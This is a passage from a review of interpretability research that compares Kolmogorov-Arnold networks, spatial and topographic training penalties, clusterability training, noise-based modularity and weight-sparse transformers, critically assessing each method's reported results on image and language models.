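Transformers contain small MLPs, which KAN layers could replace. Alves and Vicente report that an earlier design, the Kolmogorov-Arnold Transformer, gave strong results on image classification at matched numbers of parameters and operations. It replaced the splines with ratios of polynomials and let groups of connections share a function. Liu's team had suggested such grouping in the first KAN paper as a way to speed up training.

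Alves and Vicente tested several kinds of KAN layer in language models with about 14 million parameters, trained on roughly 10 million words. They trained each of the four main versions from ten random starts. In the grammar tests, a model has to give the correct sentence in each pair a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%. SwiGLU is an improved MLP layer used in many large language models.

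| Layer | Loss on unseen text | Main grammar test | Supplementary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 3.770 | 63.0% | 54.1% |
| KAN with polynomials | 3.781 | 62.8% | 54.0% |
| KAN with ratios of polynomials | 3.800 | 63.1% | 54.0% |
| Standard MLP | 3.820 | 62.4% | 54.4% |

The four models' grammar scores differ by less than one percentage point, and the standard MLP is last on the main test but first on the supplementary one. Neither KAN has a consistent advantage. The original kind of KAN, with a separate spline on every connection, did worse than all four, scoring about 59% on the main test.

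The KAN versions that performed about as well as MLPs lack part of what makes a KAN readable. The layer with polynomials, for example, differs from an MLP layer only in its nonlinear functions, which groups of neurons share. It contains the same large weight matrices, so a reader would again have to interpret thousands of weights.

Larger language models built with KANs also did worse than standard ones. At about 124 million parameters, Alves and Vicente tried a version in which a tiny MLP computes the function on each connection. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 20.96, compared with 16.58 for the standard model. At 286 million parameters, the better KAN had a 5% higher loss than an MLP model after equally long training and processed text at little more than half the speed. These were single, short runs of models that are tiny by 2026 standards,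 so they don't show that KANs can't work in language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that nobody has yet convincingly demonstrated KANs at the scale of large language models.

### Reading the curves

A KAN with only a few curves can be very informative. In relativity, for example, two velocities u and v combine as (u + v)/(1 + uv). Liu's team needed five layers to build a KAN for this formula by hand, but training found a solution with two. They could explain it in hindsight, because the formula equals tanh(artanh u + artanh v). Physicists call artanh u and artanh v rapidities, and rapidities add. Someone who had never heard of rapidity might have discovered it from a drawing of the trained network. The team also warns that such compact solutions can be harder to interpret, because they pack information into a smaller space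 than people are used to.

A more basic difficulty is that a function can have several decompositions. The first KAN paper reports that a network for xy used the identity 2xy = (x + y)² − (x² + y²), while the network in *KAN 2.0* used a difference of two squares. Each decomposition correctly describes how its network computes xy, but neither is the only way to decompose multiplication.

*On the Rate of Convergence of Kolmogorov-Arnold Network Regression Estimators* (2025) examines mathematically when the curves are unique. Some ambiguity is harmless, because a curve keeps a recognizable shape when it is shifted or rescaled and the next layer compensates. The ambiguity is more serious when the curves connecting two hidden neurons to the output are straight lines. Suppose the output is sin(x) + y². One neuron could compute sin(x) + h(x) and the other y² − h(x), where h is any function, because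 h cancels when the output adds them. The curves for x could then have almost any shape. Penalties on the size and number of functions favour simple choices of h, but a reader can't tell from a curve alone whether its shape comes from the data or from the particular training run.

Different random starts do lead to different solutions in practice. *KAN 2.0* shows two networks trained to calculate the mass of a fast-moving particle, both given the same extra inputs to make the task easier. One used only the quantities in the simplest formula and reached a loss of 10⁻⁶. The other also used a quantity that gives nearly the same answer at low speeds, and reached 10⁻⁴. The researchers say this variation can be seen "either as a feature or a bug", since a second-best solution may also be interesting. That is reasonable if users train several networks and compare them, but someone who trained only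 one would not know which kind of solution they had.

Turning the learned curves into formulas adds further uncertainty. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) tests how the error of the extracted formulas varies with the random start, the width of the network, the penalty strength and the amount of pruning. With these settings fixed, its main new extraction method had the lowest average error on seven of ten physics formulas, and the usual automatic method had the lowest on two. Another new method had the lowest on the remaining formula, but some of its runs failed. Better extraction therefore helps, but a low error doesn't prove that a formula is the right one, as the 84.0% formula for knots illustrates.

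Alves and Vicente examined how readable the curves remain in a language model. Their six-layer model with a spline on every connection had 884,736 curves in its KAN layers, too many to inspect by eye, so they took the 50 most active curves in each layer and checked how many they could fit almost perfectly with one of six simple functions, such as a straight line or a cubic.

| Spline intervals | Loss on unseen text | Curves with a simple fit |
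|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.288 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.312 | 18.7% |
| 10 | 0.371 | 13.3% |

With two intervals, each curve is a combination of only six fixed shapes, so it can't be very complicated. Even before training, about 63% of the curves had a simple fit. With more intervals, most of the simplicity disappeared. Alves and Vicente call the losses in the table comparable, but the last is 29% higher than the first, so some of the extra roughness may come from poorer training. Either way, the finer splines made this model less accurate and harder to summarize.

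The curves are still exact parts of the computation, which is an advantage over curves that researchers reconstruct from an MLP. Alves and Vicente ranked them by activity and removed the least active 20–25% with almost no loss, but removing the least active neurons from an MLP worked nearly as well. A simple curve also explains little if nobody knows what its input represents. In their model, each neuron of a KAN layer adds up 384 curves, and nothing in the design ensures that the sum has a single meaning. Superposition could therefore make a KAN as hard to understand as an MLP.

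### How Liu's team sees KANs now

In the 2025 conference version of *KAN*, Liu's team still calls KANs promising alternatives to MLPs, but now notes in the abstract that they train slowly and calls for more research on efficiency. Several team members have continued to use KANs for science. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Topological Photonics*, Ghorashi, Vaidya and colleagues used them to predict and design properties of photonic crystals, materials whose repeating structure controls how light travels. In a November 2025 talk, *Interpretable AI for Scientific Discovery*, Ruehle again drew on the KAN paper and argued that scientific discovery often requires results people can understand. Both uses fit the narrower claim in the revised abstract.

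Liu has broadened his work. The team he now leads at Tsinghua University writes on its page, *Liu Ziming AI Science Research Group*, that it does not restrict itself to "any particular solution". In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, a blog post about AI research in general, Liu (2025) criticizes the habit of moving on once a toy model has given the desired result. He would rather have researchers study such models from every angle, though he can't guarantee that this will improve performance. His criticism also applies to his team's tests of the fourth-power law, which used five functions the team already knew a KAN could represent smoothly.

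## Spatial penalties in image and language models

Liu and colleagues hoped to make trained language models more interpretable by training them further (fine-tuning) with BIMT. A search of the preprint literature found no attempt to do this. Liu and colleagues moved on to RNNs in *Growing Brains*, while Nainani kept to the digit network and left transformers to future work. Liu and colleagues' institute lists scaling to large language models as an open question in an undated summary of their paper. The two-layer transformer with 32 numbers in its residual stream is therefore the closest BIMT has come to a language model.

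Other researchers have given positions to the neurons of much larger image and language models. Most of them reward nearby neurons for behaving alike instead of penalizing connection length, and they don't swap neurons.

### What swapping would cost in a wide network

With L layers of n neurons and k important neurons in each, a round of swaps takes about n × k × L trials. If k is fixed at 30, the number of trials grows in proportion to n, but 30 neurons are 30% of a layer of 100 and only 0.3% of a layer of 10,000. To cover the same share of a wider layer, k has to grow with n, and the number of trials then grows with n².

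Each trial also covers more connections in a wider layer: 4n of them if the neighbouring layers have n neurons too, since each of the two neurons then has 2n. For a single layer, this gives:

| Neurons in the layer | Trials with k = 30 | Lengths to add up | Trials with k = 30% of the layer | Lengths to add up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,000 | 1.2 million | 3,000 | 1.2 million |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 120 million | 300,000 | 1.2 billion |
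| 10,000 | 300,000 | 12 billion | 30 million | 1.2 trillion |

Ordinary training takes far more arithmetic than the swap search. By a common rule of thumb, a training step takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). The two weight matrices on either side of a layer of 10,000 neurons hold 200 million weights. With 50,000 tokens per step, the 200 steps between two rounds of swaps take about 12,000 trillion operations on these weights alone. Even if each length takes several operations to compute, the swap search would add less than a thousandth to this total.

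Running millions of trials one after another would still be slow, and Nainani's small networks already took much longer to train with swaps. A better program could avoid most of this delay by first building a table of the connection-length penalty for every neuron at every position in the layer. This would take two matrix multiplications, which graphics cards do very fast. Each trial would then need only four numbers from the table. The table would stay valid while the program rearranged the layer, because neurons connect only to neurons in other layers.

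The computation required for swapping is therefore probably not the main obstacle. The architectural obstacles are harder because a faster computer would not remove them: the residual stream needs one order for all layers, neurons can't move between attention heads, and LayerNorm counteracts the penalty. Even if a run succeeded, much would be left to examine. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has about 124 million parameters. If BIMT removed 96.5% of them, the most that Soligo and colleagues achieved in their game-playing networks, more than four million would remain.

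### Rewarding neighbours for responding alike

In many parts of the cortex, neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, an arrangement that neuroscientists call topographic. Topographic networks imitate it. In 2024, Margalit and colleagues published an image model that does this in all its layers, and Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, carried the same idea over to language. They put the outputs of each attention layer and each MLP layer on a square grid of 28 by 28 neurons and added this term to the training loss for each layer:

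spatial loss = ½ × (1 − corr(r, d))

For every pair of neurons, r lists the correlation between their activities on the same text, and d lists 1 divided by their distance on the grid. The function corr measures how well the two lists match, from −1 to 1. The spatial loss is therefore 0 if similarity falls off with distance exactly as 1/distance does, and 1 if the pattern is reversed. To save time, the program compares only the neurons in five small, randomly chosen neighbourhoods of each layer at each step.

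Suppose three neurons A, B and C lie in a row. The correlation is 0.8 between A and B, 0.8 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. These values are proportional to the inverse distances of 1, 1 and ½, so the loss is 0. If B and C swap places, the loss rises to 0.75. The term therefore breaks permutation symmetry, as BIMT's wiring cost does.

A program can calculate the wiring cost from the weights without running the network, but Rathi and colleagues' loss contains no weights. A network can therefore reach a spatial loss of 0 with every possible connection in place, and removing a useless connection doesn't lower the loss. Nor do neighbours have to be very similar. The loss depends on the pattern of the correlations, not their size, so correlations of 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 would also give a loss of 0 in the example.

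Connections between layers don't become short either. Rathi and colleagues shuffled the positions separately for each layer, because otherwise the model passed the same spatial pattern from layer to layer. BIMT would reward such alignment, since it penalizes connections least when they link neurons at the same position in adjacent layers. In the shuffled model, a signal that stays in the same entry of the residual stream has a different position on the map at every layer.

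Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, use weights, but in the opposite way to BIMT. Their method arranges a layer's neurons on a grid, so that the weights from any one input form a small picture. It blurs the picture by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. The training then rewards similarity between the original and the blurred picture:

total loss = prediction loss − τ × (average cosine similarity)

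Here τ is the strength of the spatial term, and cosine similarity is 1 if two pictures are the same apart from their overall brightness. An input with equal weights to all neurons has a similarity of 1, although it uses every connection. An input that connects to a single neuron has a similarity of about ⅓, if blurring replaces each block of nine weights by its average. This loss therefore favours the dense layer over the single connection, which BIMT would normally favour.

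*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2026) describes smoothness as an efficient proxy for short wiring that reduces the need for long connections. In a brain, neurons that respond alike often have to communicate, so placing them close together saves wire. But neurons within one layer of an MLP or a transformer have no direct connections to each other, so placing similar ones side by side saves no wire between them.

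*Topoformer* (2025) is closer to BIMT in this respect. It allows only local connections in part of the attention mechanism. The researchers scaled this up to a version of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, and reported no significant loss of performance. But the model has only one attention head per layer, and Rathi and colleagues found that its clusters did not reliably separate nouns from verbs.

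### Scores with and without the spatial term

Margalit and colleagues' model is a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with about 12 million parameters. Deb and colleagues trained the same kind of network on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and applied their spatial loss in the same eight places. Margalit and colleagues' model lost 6% in accuracy compared with its non-topographic baseline, and Deb and colleagues' model lost 3% compared with its own. The comparison isn't exact, because Margalit and colleagues trained theirs without category labels. The drop in accuracy also depends heavily on the strength of the spatial term, and at the highest setting, τ = 50, Deb and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost 25%.

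A larger network can make up for the lost performance. Deb and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a weak spatial term, and it did about as well as an ordinary ResNet-18. They also trained two kinds of language model with about 125 million parameters, one on Wikipedia and the other on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. On a grammar test, the Wikipedia models scored about the same as their baseline, and the web-text models came close to theirs.

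Three other models have exact scores. Rathi and colleagues' language model is about the size of GPT-2 small. In *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) trained a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, an already trained model with roughly 3 billion parameters that takes in images, sound and text.

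| Model | Training data | Test | Without spatial term | With spatial term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and colleagues | 10 billion tokens | Loss on unseen text (lower is better) | 2.966 | 3.075 |
| | | Choosing the grammatical sentence of two | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| | | Language tasks after fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Ranka and colleagues | 127,000 photographs | Accuracy on 100 categories | 61.2% | 59.6% |
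| AlKhamissi and colleagues | 4,500 videos | Questions about images with sound | 43.70% | 43.78% |

The spatial model's higher loss means its perplexity is about 12% higher. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test, and the model's margin above that score fell by about a fifth. Rathi and colleagues understate this decline when they write that the spatial organization comes "at virtually no cost to performance". The spatial model did better on the fine-tuned tasks, possibly because the spatial term prevents overfitting. Rathi and colleagues compare one model of each kind, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

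The largest model had no measurable loss in performance, but its training made this likely, because AlKhamissi and colleagues fine-tuned it to reproduce the original model's outputs. They list this dependence on the original model and the small amount of data as limitations. Their result shows that a map can be added to a capable model with little data. It is weak evidence on whether a large model trained from scratch under a spatial loss would perform as well as an ordinary one.

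After each layer, they inserted a trainable matrix that maps the layer's activity to positions on a sheet, and the model then maps it back. This matters for BIMT because it avoids the problem of moving neurons in a finished model. Gradient descent can adjust the matrix, so the method needs no swaps. The disadvantage for someone trying to read the network is that each point on the sheet can be a mixture of many of the original neurons.

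### What became visible

Margalit and colleagues' image model developed several features of the visual cortex. Its early layers contain pinwheels, where the line angle that units respond to most strongly rotates around a central point, and its later layers have regions that respond to particular categories. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* compares models of this type with brain scans. The models reproduced the division between animate and inanimate things on the underside of the visual cortex, but not the layout on the side of the cortex, where objects are arranged by their relation to actions.

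In Deb and colleagues' image networks, the regions for faces and bodies largely coincided, while the region for scenes lay elsewhere, as in the brain. In their language models, neurons formed groups according to how far back in the text a word can still affect them. One group fitted neither of the two curves used to describe this effect, and the researchers don't know what that group does.

Rathi and colleagues found some clusters that respond more strongly to nouns and others that respond more strongly to verbs. They measured the clustering with Moran's I, a statistic that is near 0 for a random arrangement and near 1 if neighbours have similar values.

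| | Before blurring | After blurring |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topographic language model | 0.48 | 0.81 |

Human brain scans score 0.96. Rathi and colleagues blurred the model's maps to imitate the averaging in such scans. But blurring makes any map smoother, and it raised an ordinary model's score more than the spatial loss did. The unblurred scores are the relevant ones for someone who wants to read the network itself, and they still show a clear effect. The clusters also depend on meaning. The score was 0.80 for concrete words such as "goose" and "knit", and 0.23 for abstract words such as "clue" and "dwell".

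AlKhamissi and colleagues' map covers the whole model, with vision and hearing side by side and language above them. Its regions include ones for faces, scenes, speech, voices and arithmetic problems. They also used the model to look for unknown regions in the human brain, and found areas in brain scans that respond to animals and to natural landscapes. This is a promising way to generate hypotheses about the brain. But a version fine-tuned without the spatial loss matched the responses of human brain regions about as well, so the spatial loss evidently changed where the selective neurons lie more than what they respond to.

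### Regions and circuits

The neurons in a face region are active when the model is shown a face, but researchers have to intervene on them to learn what the model uses them for. When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the 10% most face-selective neurons in the vision part, the model almost completely stopped identifying faces but still recognized most bodies, scenes and objects. When they stimulated 15% of the face-selective neurons, the model reported a face in nearly every image. The same intervention on the other regions had much weaker effects.

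This is strong evidence that the model needs these neurons to identify faces, but not that the map was necessary. AlKhamissi and colleagues chose the neurons by their responses, and they acknowledge that this can also be done in ordinary models. Testing the map itself would require suppressing every neuron in a given patch, including those that don't respond to faces, and checking whether the damage was equally specific.

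Ranka and colleagues tried to measure directly whether a spatial penalty helps interpretability. Their penalty is the sum of squared differences between the weights of neighbouring neurons. They call it TopoLoss, the name Deb and colleagues use for a penalty with a different formula. For each of 20 categories, they picked the 16 neurons that the category activated most. They then used activation patching to copy these neurons' activity from an image of that category into the network as it processed another image, and measured how much the output score changed. The patching ratio compares this change with the effect of copying the activity of 16 random neurons.

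| Penalty strength | Patching ratio | Average distance between the 16 neurons | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.68 | 10.60 | 61.2% |
| 0.1 | 2.27 | 10.53 | 61.4% |
| 1 | 2.79 | 9.95 | 59.6% |

Ranka and colleagues conclude that the penalty concentrates the causes of a decision in "spatially local structures". The ratio did rise, but even under the strong penalty the chosen neurons were only 6% closer together than random neurons, which are 10.62 apart on average on this grid. Under the weak penalty, the ratio had already made half of its total rise, while the distance had not changed significantly, so something other than spatial grouping must explain at least part of the effect. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, because the 60 measurements at each strength come from only three networks, and a comparison of the networks themselves was not significant (p = 0.082).

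Single neurons did not become easier to label. On a scale where 1 means that a neuron responds to only one category, the average was 0.234 without a penalty and 0.236 with the strong one. Ranka and colleagues also used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a combination of many possible features, to look for signs of reduced superposition. The strong penalty lowered the average number of active features by 11%, from 1,274 to 1,134. But differences in accuracy accounted for 72% of the variation in this count between networks. These counts also don't fit the description of the autoencoder, which should allow only 32 active features at a time.

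A compact region that passes every causal test is still not a circuit. To explain how a model recognizes a face, a circuit has to include the connections that bring information into the region, the steps performed there, and the connections that lead to the answer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out that the activity of individual neurons often doesn't explain how a brain computes something, and that the complete wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* didn't explain the animal's behaviour. Topographic maps show activity, while BIMT's drawings show wiring.

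Combining the two would be difficult if the maps made the wiring denser. Deb and colleagues report that their networks tolerate pruning better than ordinary ones, and they interpret this as a sign of sparser weights. Redundancy would also explain it, since a neuron is easier to remove when its neighbours have similar weights. Another of their tests supports this explanation. They shrank the grids of a language model by 80% by merging neighbouring neurons' weights, which reduced the model from 125.6 to 102.3 million parameters, and strongly topographic models kept their performance. This is useful for compression, but anyone trying to follow a computation would still find many neurons doing nearly the same thing, each with its own connections.

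Whether a spatial layout improves a network's performance seems to depend on the task. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, gave each neuron of a small RNN access to only part of the input, such as a band of neighbouring sound frequencies. These networks recognized spoken digits better than networks whose neurons each received the same number of randomly chosen inputs, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the order of the frequencies. Applying an L1 penalty to a network with access to all inputs recovered only part of the advantage. The advantage also shrank as they gave each neuron more internal memory, and on spoken digits it vanished. Text has no obvious counterpart to a frequency scale or the plane of an image. If the same pattern holds for large language models,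 a spatial layout is unlikely to improve their performance, and its value would have to come from making them easier for people to read.

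## Readable networks without a spatial layout

Neurons don't need positions to form modules. Clune and colleagues' networks became modular when the researchers penalized only the number of connections. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, reviews evidence that modules also arise when a network learns several tasks, or when its environment changes but the subproblems stay the same. BIMT's geometry may therefore be needed only for drawing the network.

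### Penalizing connections between clusters

The first researchers to measure modules in ordinary image networks treated each trained network as a graph and used a program to divide its neurons into clusters. For each cluster, they divided the total weight of the connections leaving it by the total weight of all connections attached to it, then added up the results. With four equal clusters, the sum is 0 if no connection crosses between clusters and about 3 if connections are placed without regard to the clusters. Their paper, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*, calls trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense", although they were more modular than random ones. The follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, therefore tried to train for clusterability, either by adding a term for it to the loss or by starting from weights that already formed clusters. MLPs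 became more clusterable with little reduction in accuracy.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, use a simpler measure. They assign every neuron in two neighbouring layers to a cluster and calculate

C = squared weights inside clusters / all squared weights

With k equal clusters, C is about 1/k if the connections ignore the clusters and 1 if none crosses between them. An ordinary network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, scored only 0.6 for two clusters, even though a clustering program had chosen the division. The new training loss is

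total loss = prediction loss − λ × C

with λ = 40. At that strength, raising C by 0.01 is worth as much as lowering the prediction loss by 0.4.

Golechha and colleagues put the first neurons of each layer in the first cluster, the next ones in the second, and so on. They don't need to know which neurons belong together, because hidden neurons are interchangeable before training. A cleverer initial division gave no lasting advantage. They must choose the number and size of the clusters, whereas in BIMT these emerge from training. C doesn't measure the connections within a cluster. Two layers of 100 neurons, each divided into four equal clusters, can keep 2,500 connections and still have a perfect score, so each cluster may be as tangled as an ordinary network.

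The networks lost little accuracy. A one-layer transformer solved modular addition with all its components fully divided, and the clustered CIFAR-10 network was more than 95% accurate on each category. Golechha and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text and looked for the highest C that each layer could reach before performance fell. Some connections between clusters therefore remain in that model.

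The researchers ran the CIFAR-10 network with only one cluster active, and then with only that cluster disabled. One cluster was enough to recognize deer, and the network couldn't recognize them without it. This is better evidence than Liu and colleagues had for modular addition, where they removed modules but didn't run any module alone. In GPT-2, one or two of the four clusters were enough for most correct predictions, while a version trained without the clusterability term often needed three or four. The GPT-2 result is harder to interpret, because one cluster would also be enough if all four had identical abilities.

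Golechha and colleagues also report smaller circuits for the CIFAR-10 categories, as does an earlier paper on a similar penalty, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (2024). They measure a circuit's size as the share of the network's parameters that remains after a program removes every connection the category doesn't need. Part of the reduction is automatic, because one of four isolated clusters contains only a sixteenth of the connections in an undivided layer. A category that needs a single cluster therefore has a small circuit even if nobody can understand how it works.

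### Modules from noise

The more active a biological neuron is, the more its activity fluctuates. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (Qian, Liang and Fiete, 2025) imitates this in an MLP with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. The MLP has four inputs and four outputs, and each output is a different random function of one input. During training, each hidden neuron received noise with variance proportional to |h|^α, where h is the neuron's activity. The network formed four modules when α was 1 or 2, but mixed its inputs when α was 0, which makes all neurons equally noisy.

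With one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by

σ² × (sum over all outgoing connections of w² × |h|^α)

where σ is the strength of the noise and w the weight of the connection. A small example shows how this favours modules. Suppose two hidden neurons have to pass on two independent signals, a and b, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a modular design, one neuron carries a and the other carries b. In a mixed design, they carry (a + b)/√2 and (a − b + 1)/√2, and the outputs recover a and b by adding and subtracting. The 1 keeps the second neuron's activity from becoming negative, which the nonlinear function would distort.

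| Noise | Extra error, modular design | Extra error, mixed design |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2.00 σ² | 2.00 σ² |
| α = 1 | 1.00 σ² | 1.41 σ² |
| α = 2 | 0.67 σ² | 1.17 σ² |

Noise with α = 0 has the same effect as an ordinary penalty on squared weights, so it favours neither design. The other kinds of noise favour the modular design because the mixed neurons have to be more active. A linear network can pass on negative numbers and doesn't need the added 1, so both designs have the same extra error for α = 2. This agrees with the experiment, in which a linear network did not form modules.

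Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and used the formula itself as a penalty, which also produced modules. They make the modules visible by sorting the neurons into clusters after training, so they need neither positions nor swaps. Stronger noise makes the modules clearer but increases the error, and BIMT has a similar trade-off.

The more serious limitation is that modules appear only with enough training examples, and the number required grows exponentially with the number of separate parts in the task. For example, if ten values were enough to learn each function, a task with four inputs might take 10⁴ examples and one with eight inputs 10⁸. Someone who already knew the modules might need only ten examples, because each one contains a value for every function. Qian and colleagues found that networks that start out modular generalize far beyond their training data, but a network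 that has to discover the modules first needs much of the data that the modules would have saved. Liu and colleagues' formulas had at most four inputs, so their results don't show whether BIMT has the same problem.

### Holding most weights at zero

The largest readable networks come from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, most with eight layers, to predict Python code. After every training step, they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduce the number of weights kept over the first half of training, until about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if its next update is large enough.

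Unlike an L1 penalty, this rule doesn't shrink the weights it keeps. It also avoids most of BIMT's difficulties with transformers, because the neurons have no positions to swap. Gao and colleagues did replace LayerNorm, but with a similar step that keeps zero values at zero.

To look for circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, it must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A program searches for the fewest nodes that can do each task. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has a switch, and gradient descent adjusts the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of nodes left on. The program fixes the nodes that are switched off at their average activity. It aims for a loss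 of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues measured circuit size mainly by counting edges, the nonzero weights between a circuit's nodes. This favours sparse models to some extent, because almost every weight between two nodes of a dense model is nonzero. They also fixed only the circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the model running, which severely damaged performance on the task.

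The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 in the circuit, so a person could plausibly trace them without knowing the task.

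A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets give an average of 0.1 among 20 symbols, but only 0.02 among 100. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. The complete model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the researchers used the circuit to predict a mistake that they hadn't used to find the circuit.

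Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits in detail. They chose ones that looked simple and spent about a day on each. Even the bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. In harder tasks, some concepts remain spread over several nodes that also have other functions.

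Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics cards are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. One widely used Nvidia chip does this about 16 times faster than the scattered arithmetic that suits a sparse matrix. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

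Making a model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made it more capable and its circuits smaller. But Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge a year later.

They also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with a "bridge" at each layer that translates activity between the two. Training encourages calculations that start in one model and cross a bridge into the other to produce the dense model's predictions. The researchers then changed a single node in the sparse model, which represents the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. In a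 second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, the effect was weaker. These two cases show that a sparse model can help find a way to change a dense model's behavior, but they don't show that both models compute the answer in the same way.

### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' work with models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. Drori counted nodes instead of edges, so the advantage doesn't come only from how Gao and colleagues measure size. However, a small circuit can do a task without being what the full model uses.

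Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the next word had to be "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. Learning the nonsense rule would not have helped the model in training, so the search must have created this behaviour by choosing which nodes to keep.

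Another test used sentences with two names, where the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. When both names had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong, evidently because they relied on the second name.

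Drori concludes that the search method is at fault, not necessarily sparse training. These experiments also set unused nodes to zero instead of fixing them at their averages, which usually gave smaller circuits but perhaps less faithful ones. Gao and colleagues tested their prediction about long lists on the complete model, which answers part of the criticism. The other circuits need similar tests. BIMT avoids this problem on small tasks because a reader can see the whole network instead of having to search for a part of it.

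Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined weights without choosing a task first. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe where in the text the removal mattered, and tested the description on new text. A description passed if restoring the weight only in the places described undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The description also had to cover no more than half of the text.

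| Model | Nonzero weights that reliably passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of the same design | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a standard small language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helped, but at least 85% of the remaining weights still had no reliable short description. Even a successful description specifies only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

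### Comparison with BIMT

| Method | What training discourages | Scale | Cost | How researchers assessed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | Long connections | Small MLPs and a two-layer transformer | Up to 10.8 times the squared error on a formula | Drawings, modularity scores, removal of modules |
| Clusterability | Connections between preset clusters | Up to GPT-2 small | Little accuracy, but GPT-2's clusters stay partly connected | Running and disabling clusters, circuit size |
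| Noise-based penalty | Strong connections from active neurons | MLP with three hidden layers of 32 neurons | Higher error, and exponentially more data for more modules | Separate clusters in the weights |
| Weight sparsity | More than a fixed number of nonzero weights | Transformers with up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute at equal ability | Circuit size, and detailed study of three circuits |

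The drawbacks of BIMT and weight sparsity look very different partly because researchers measured them differently. Liu and colleagues compared the errors of networks of the same size, while Gao and colleagues compared the compute used by models of the same ability. A BIMT network made large enough to match an ordinary network's accuracy might also need much more compute than the modest increase in training time measured by Soligo and colleagues suggests.

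None of the other three methods needs geometry, and two of them have worked on much larger models than BIMT has, so a connection-length penalty is probably not essential for readable structure. It may still help, since Soligo and colleagues found that a length penalty produced better separated modules at equal reward. A fairer test would train the same network with each method and compare the results at equal accuracy.

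### Analysing ordinary models afterwards

The strongest reason to analyse ordinary models is that they are the ones people use. Training a readable replacement for a leading model would be far too expensive. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls interpretable pretraining "a downside of our approach". His team accepts this downside because interpretable pretraining makes the circuits so clean.

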